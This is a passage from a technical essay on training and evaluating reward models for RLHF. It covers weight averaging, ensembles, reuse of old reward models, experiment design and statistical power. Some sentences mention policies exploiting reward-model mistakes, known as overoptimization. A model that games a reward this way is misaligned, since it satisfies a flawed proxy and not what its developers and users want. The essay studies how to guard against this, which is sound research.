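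score with weights (φ₀ + change) ≈ score with weights φ₀ + g · change

where g is the gradient of the score. This is linear in the change, so averaging the changes also averages the scores. The approximation gets worse as the models move further apart. It also assumes that they share a head, so a team that plans to average should draw one random head and use it in every round.

Averaging keeps the changes that the models share. If a weight rises by 0.04 in all four rounds' models, it rises by 0.04 in the average, but if it rises in only one and stays the same in the others, the average rises by only 0.01. This can reduce noise from a single batch, but it also weakens a new preference. If the guidelines change in round 4, three of the four models will still follow the old standard.

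Ramé and colleagues introduced this kind of averaging in 2024 as WARM (weight-averaged reward models) and found that it did better than ensembles. Wolf and colleagues averaged models from different rounds and saw no significant advantage, except at middle distances from the starting policy. Neither the ensemble nor the weight average clearly beat the latest model alone, and neither matched a fresh model trained on all the labels. One likely reason, according to Wolf and colleagues, is that their models had trained on answers from very different policies, whereas the earlier studies combined models trained on similar data.

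Developers can also combine the scores more cautiously than by taking the mean. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested worst-case optimisation, which uses the lowest score in the ensemble, and uncertainty-weighted optimisation, which lowers the score when the models disagree. Both are meant to handle answers that some of the models score too highly. If four models give an answer 1.0, 0.9, 1.1 and −0.6, the mean is 0.6 but the worst case is −0.6, so worst-case optimisation doesn't reward the policy for writing similar answers.

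Taking the worst case across rounds, though, lets a low score from any old reward model override the others. The −0.6 might come from the newest model, which has learned to detect a trick the others missed, or from the oldest, which was never trained on answers of that quality. The scores also need a common scale, because a model whose scores were all 5 points higher would almost never give the lowest one.

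Wolf and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 160-million-parameter reward models, which generally did better. Ensembles gained the most, and by round 4 they came close to the result from training on all the labels. Researchers who tested only one model size could therefore have dismissed ensembles too early.

### Using old reward models to collect better labels

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, use old reward models to help decide which policy writes the answers that people compare. The method does not reuse the old models' weights or train on labels they produce. It assumes that several reward models are available and that nobody knows in advance how closely each one matches human preferences. These could include a previous round's reward model or one trained for another language.

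In outline, the procedure is:

1. For each old reward model, find the policy that does best under it, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy.
2. Estimate how good each of these policies is by people's standards. The practical version uses its win rate against the policy that is currently training.
3. Use the best candidate to help write the next answers for people to label.
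4. Update the policy on the new labels.
5. Add one more candidate, trained on all the labels collected so far. Huang and colleagues call this self-transfer.

The reasoning depends on coverage, which measures how well one policy's answers represent those of the best policy, π*. For a policy π, it is

coverage = average over π*'s answers of (probability under π* / probability under π)

A coverage of 1 is perfect, and larger values are worse. Suppose the best policy writes answer A 83% of the time and answer B 17% of the time. A policy that writes each answer half the time has a coverage of 0.83²/0.5 + 0.17²/0.5, or about 1.4. A policy that writes A only 1% of the time has a coverage of about 69, and people could label hundreds of its answers and hardly ever see A.

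Nobody knows π* in advance, so developers can't calculate coverage directly. Huang and colleagues prove that they can use a policy's quality as a guide:

coverage ≤ 1 + κ × (value of π* − value of π) / β

β is the strength of the penalty, and a policy's value is its average true score minus the penalty. The factor κ depends only on β and the largest possible score. In the example, suppose the true scores are 0.8 for A and 0 for B, β is 0.5, and the starting policy writes A and B equally often. The best policy then writes A 83% of the time. The starting policy's value is 0.145 below the best possible and κ is about 27, so the bound on its coverage is 8.9, while its true coverage is 1.4. The bound is loose, but it shrinks to 1 as the policy's value approaches the best possible, so a policy that people rate highly can't be missing too many of the best answers.

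This holds only because of the penalty. Without it, a policy that always wrote the second-best answer could be almost as good as the best policy and still never produce the best answer.

If at least one of the old reward models is good, the theoretical version of the method loses less quality early in training. Later, the total loss over T steps grows in proportion to √T, up to logarithmic factors, so the average loss per step roughly halves when T quadruples. Huang and colleagues tested the practical version by training T5, a family of small language models, to write summaries.

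If the old reward model is poor, it can waste labels here by selecting weak answers for people to compare, but its mistakes don't enter the new model's starting weights. A team can also combine this method with inheritance, since the labels it collects can train a model from any starting point. For the same reason, an experiment that used the method only for the inherited model would provide little evidence about the value of the inherited weights.

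### The missing experiment

No published study tests all four combinations in the two-by-two table. Wu and colleagues' trial of inheritance was inconclusive, and the other studies changed too much at once. The experiment would need those four combinations plus inheritance with replay, the form of inheritance developers would be most likely to use.

*RGDT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for decisions that must follow written rules, contains a good example of matching. Its three reward models differ only in how much of an answer's reasoning they receive and in the kind of supervision they get. They have the same 9-billion-parameter backbone, data split, example weights, optimiser and limit of two passes. The researchers trained each version three times.

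For weight inheritance, "everything else" can't include both labels and computation, since training on all the labels takes longer. The experiment should therefore run twice. With four rounds of 10,000 labels, the last round would look like this:

| Method | Round 4 training data, matched on labels | Round 4 training data, matched on computation |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh start, new labels | 10,000 new | 10,000 new |
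| Fresh start, all labels | 40,000 from all rounds | 10,000 drawn from all rounds |
| Inheritance, new labels | 10,000 new | 10,000 new |
| Inheritance, all labels | 40,000 from all rounds | 10,000 drawn from all rounds |
| Inheritance with replay | 10,000 new, 1,500 old | 8,500 new, 1,500 old |

Matching the methods on labels shows which one produces the best reward model for a fixed labelling budget. Matching them on computation tests whether a method won only because it trained for longer. But a cap of 10,000 training examples favours inheritance, because the inherited model has already had three rounds of training. Raising the cap to 40,000, counting repeats, would let the methods that use only new labels make up to four passes over them, and they could stop earlier if their validation accuracy began to fall.

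If each reward model trains its own policy, the policies soon write different answers, and the reward models no longer learn from the same data. Researchers could first use answers from one fixed series of policies for every method, which would isolate how well each reward model learns. They could then let each reward model train its own policy over all four rounds. A method might do well with the fixed policies but badly when its reward models train their own, for instance because its policy exploited a mistake that the next reward model inherited.

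Several smaller choices could also decide the result:

- **Learning rates.** An inherited model may need a lower rate than a fresh one, so each method should get its own search, with the same number of trials and without using the test labels.
- **Number of copies.** If the researchers keep the best of five fresh models, they should keep the best of five inherited ones. Otherwise they should compare averages.
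- **Label budgets.** Batches of 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 would show where the learning curves meet. The smaller batches should be subsets of the larger ones, so that a lucky batch doesn't bend the curve.
- **Preference shift.** A simulated judge makes this easy to control. Researchers could subtract a penalty for length from the gold score after round 2, and report what share of the old labels would now be different.

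The main results would be each model's accuracy on old and new preferences, the number of labels it needs to reach a target, and the quality of the policy trained with it. For old preferences, researchers should use the forgetting measure from the previous section and score outdated pairs by their corrected labels.

Estimating how many labels a model needs to reach a target accuracy requires interpolating between points on its learning curve. Suppose the fresh model reaches 68% with 5,000 new labels and 71% with 10,000, and the target is 70%. If accuracy rises evenly with each doubling, the model needs 5,000 × 2^(2/3), or about 7,900 labels. This estimate is sensitive to small errors in accuracy. If a doubling adds 2 points, a 1-point error changes the estimated number of labels by about 41%.

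The most useful plot for comparing policies shows gold score against KL divergence, but only when the policies were trained in the same way. Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence doesn't reliably measure how much a policy has been optimised when the optimisation methods differ.

Wolf and colleagues also compared the distribution of a reward model's scores with that of the gold reward model's. They put both sets of scores on the same scale and calculated the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. This can reveal errors among very high scores, which have little effect on the average but a strong effect on a policy trained to maximize the score. It doesn't measure whether the models agree on any particular answer. If the scores are symmetric around zero, reversing the sign of every score reverses every ranking but leaves the distribution unchanged.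 In round 4, reward models trained only on the latest batch had consistently low discrepancies, but the policies trained with them had lower gold scores than policies trained with reward models that used all the labels.

The experiment is feasible at Wolf and colleagues' scale. One run of four rounds took about 35 hours on a single A100 graphics processor, and scoring the results took another 18. Five methods, three label budgets, two kinds of matching and eight seeds make 240 runs, or about 12,700 processor hours. Eight processors could finish that in just over two months. The same experiment with human labels and a large model would cost far more, so a team might run only the two or three methods that did best in simulation.

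### How many test pairs a comparison needs

Suppose an inherited reward model is truly 1 percentage point more accurate than a fresh one, with both at around 70%. Researchers usually design experiments to have a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance, called the test's power, of detecting the difference if it is real. To meet both conditions, the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 times the standard error of the measured difference.

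A model with 70% accuracy gets each pair right or wrong with a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the two models have separate test sets of n pairs each, the variance of the difference between them is 0.42/n. Setting the true difference δ to 2.80 standard errors gives

n = 2.80² × 0.42 / δ²

With δ = 0.01, this is about 33,000 pairs for each model.

Testing both models on the same pairs is much more efficient. A pair that both models rank correctly, or both get wrong, doesn't affect the difference. Only the pairs where exactly one model is right count. If these make up a share q of the test set, then

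n = 2.80² × (q − δ²) / δ²

If the two models disagree on 10% of pairs (q = 10%), only the inherited model might be right on 5.5% of all pairs and only the fresh model on 4.5%. Detecting this one-point difference in accuracy takes about 7,800 pairs scored by both models.

| True difference | Separate test sets: pairs per model | Shared test set, q = 10% | Shared test set, q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
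| 1 point | 33,000 | 7,800 | 15,700 |
| 2 points | 8,200 | 2,000 | 3,900 |
| 3 points | 3,700 | 860 | 1,700 |

At Wu and colleagues' rate of 1.8 minutes per label, labelling a shared test set to detect a 1-point difference takes about 230 hours, compared with 2,000 for two separate sets. Sharing helps because the models are similar. If two models were each right 70% of the time but made unrelated mistakes, they would disagree on 42% of pairs, and each would need as many test pairs as it would with separate sets. Developers can estimate q without new labels by counting how often the two models choose different answers.

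A test with 1,000 shared pairs is much too small to detect a 1-point difference reliably. With q at 10%, the standard error is also 1 point, so the test would detect the difference only about 17% of the time, and the better model would score lower about 16% of the time. A result has to reach about 2 points to be significant, so any significant result in the right direction would be at least about twice the true difference.

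A finding of "no significant difference" does not show that inheritance is harmless. If the models tied on those 1,000 pairs, the 95% confidence interval would still run from 2 points worse to 2 points better. A team that wants to inherit weights to save computation needs to show that the loss is smaller than some limit. Ruling out a loss of 1 point when the models are equally good also takes about 7,800 shared pairs.

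These numbers apply when the pairs are independent. If a test set has four pairs per prompt, and the results on pairs from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2, the required number of pairs rises by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, to about 12,500.

Comparing one trained model from each method isn't enough to tell which method is better, because training again with a different seed changes the accuracy. If the standard deviation across seeds is 0.6 points, the difference between two averages of eight runs has a standard error of 0.3 points from seeds alone. Adding the error from 7,800 test pairs brings the total to about 0.47 points and lowers the power from 80% to roughly 57%. Getting back to 80% would take about 16 seeds per method and 12,000 test pairs. Giving both methods the same seeds and data order may reduce the noise somewhat.

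Five methods give ten pairwise comparisons. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be about 40%, so the researchers should name the main comparison in advance. I'd choose inheritance with replay against a fresh start on all the labels, because a team that has kept its old labels would have to decide between those two.

### What a simulated judge leaves out

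A gold reward model can supply 12,000 test labels at almost no cost, but it stands in for the human preferences developers care about. If it overrates long answers, the method that learns this bias fastest will seem the most accurate, and its policy will get the highest gold scores. Gao and colleagues' setup can't measure the gold model's own errors, because it compares learned reward models with the gold model rather than with people. A second judge that supplied none of the training labels would catch some of these errors, though two judges trained on similar data may have the same bias.

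Simulated labels can also have too little noise. Gao and colleagues trained on labels without noise, while *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* added noise because real labelers make mistakes and disagree. The amount of noise affects how useful inherited weights are. In the earlier one-number calculation, an old estimate from 10,000 labels was worth about 385 new ones after a shift of 0.05. If each label had a quarter of the noise variance, the old estimate would be worth only 99. Relearning a preference from scratch takes fewer labels when they are clean, so a noise-free experiment could underestimate how much inheritance saves.

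People should therefore judge the final comparison between policies. If one policy's answers truly win 55% of the time, detecting this with 80% power takes about 780 comparisons, or roughly 24 hours of labelling at Wu and colleagues' rate. A true win rate of 52% would take about 4,900 comparisons and 150 hours.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar pairs

A test with accurate human labels can still mislead if its pairs come from the same source as the training pairs. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others with the same broad aim, such as helpfulness. They studied weak-to-strong training, in which a small model learns from a dataset's own labels and then labels new pairs for a larger model.

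The table gives accuracy for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, and tested on three datasets. The figures are averages over three seeds, except those in the distance penalty row, which are the small model's accuracy plus the published gains.

| How the large model trained | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic's helpfulness data | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
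| On the dataset's own labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| On the small model's labels | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Same, with a reward for confident predictions | 71.9% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| Same, with a penalty on distance from the original weights | 76.7% | 57.1% | 72.9% |
| Same, with anchored representations | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |

Rewarding confident predictions lowers the score by 3.8 points on HelpSteer3 but raises it by 6.6 points on Anthropic's data, so a team that tested only on HelpSteer3 would reject it. The ranking of the last two rows, anchoring and the distance penalty, also depends on the test. Anchoring adds a penalty when the model's internal representation of an answer moves away from that of the original language model. It did better than the distance penalty on Anthropic's data and worse on UltraFeedback. Its 0.9-point lead on HelpSteer3 could easily be chance, because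 that test set has only 915 pairs.

The drop from 79.3% to 61.0% in the first row overstates the effect of the shift. Anthropic's labels are harder to predict, and the same Llama model reached only 72.6% on them even when it trained on Anthropic's own data. So 6.7 of the 18.3 points come from the harder test, and 11.6 from training on a different dataset. Likewise, developers can't fairly compare an inherited reward model's accuracy on round 1 and round 4 labels until they know what accuracy a model trained for each round could reach.

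Across all pairs of datasets, Le and colleagues found that models trained with the small model's labels and anchoring were 5.5 points behind models trained on the target dataset. Better labels wouldn't have closed most of that gap, since models trained on the source dataset's own labels were still 5.2 points behind.

Consecutive rounds of one project are probably much more alike than these datasets are. The preferred answers in HelpSteer3 average 389 tokens, and those in Anthropic's helpfulness data average 56. The prompts, annotators and instructions differ too, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference caused the damage. A project can separate some of these causes by labelling two extra test sets each round. Old answers labelled under the new guidelines measure the change in standards, and new answers labelled under the old guidelines measure the change in the policy.

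Accuracy on pairs is only a proxy for how well a policy trains on the scores. As a partial check, Le and colleagues had their reward models choose the best of four answers. The anchored models picked the right answer 2.2 points more often than the plain ones, so the two ranked the same way as on pairs. But choosing the best of four moves a policy by at most log 4 − 3/4, or about 0.64 nats, while Wolf and colleagues' methods differed most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. Distances from different optimisation methods aren't strictly comparable, but this gap is so large that a reward model could do well at choosing among four answers and still fail badly in full training.
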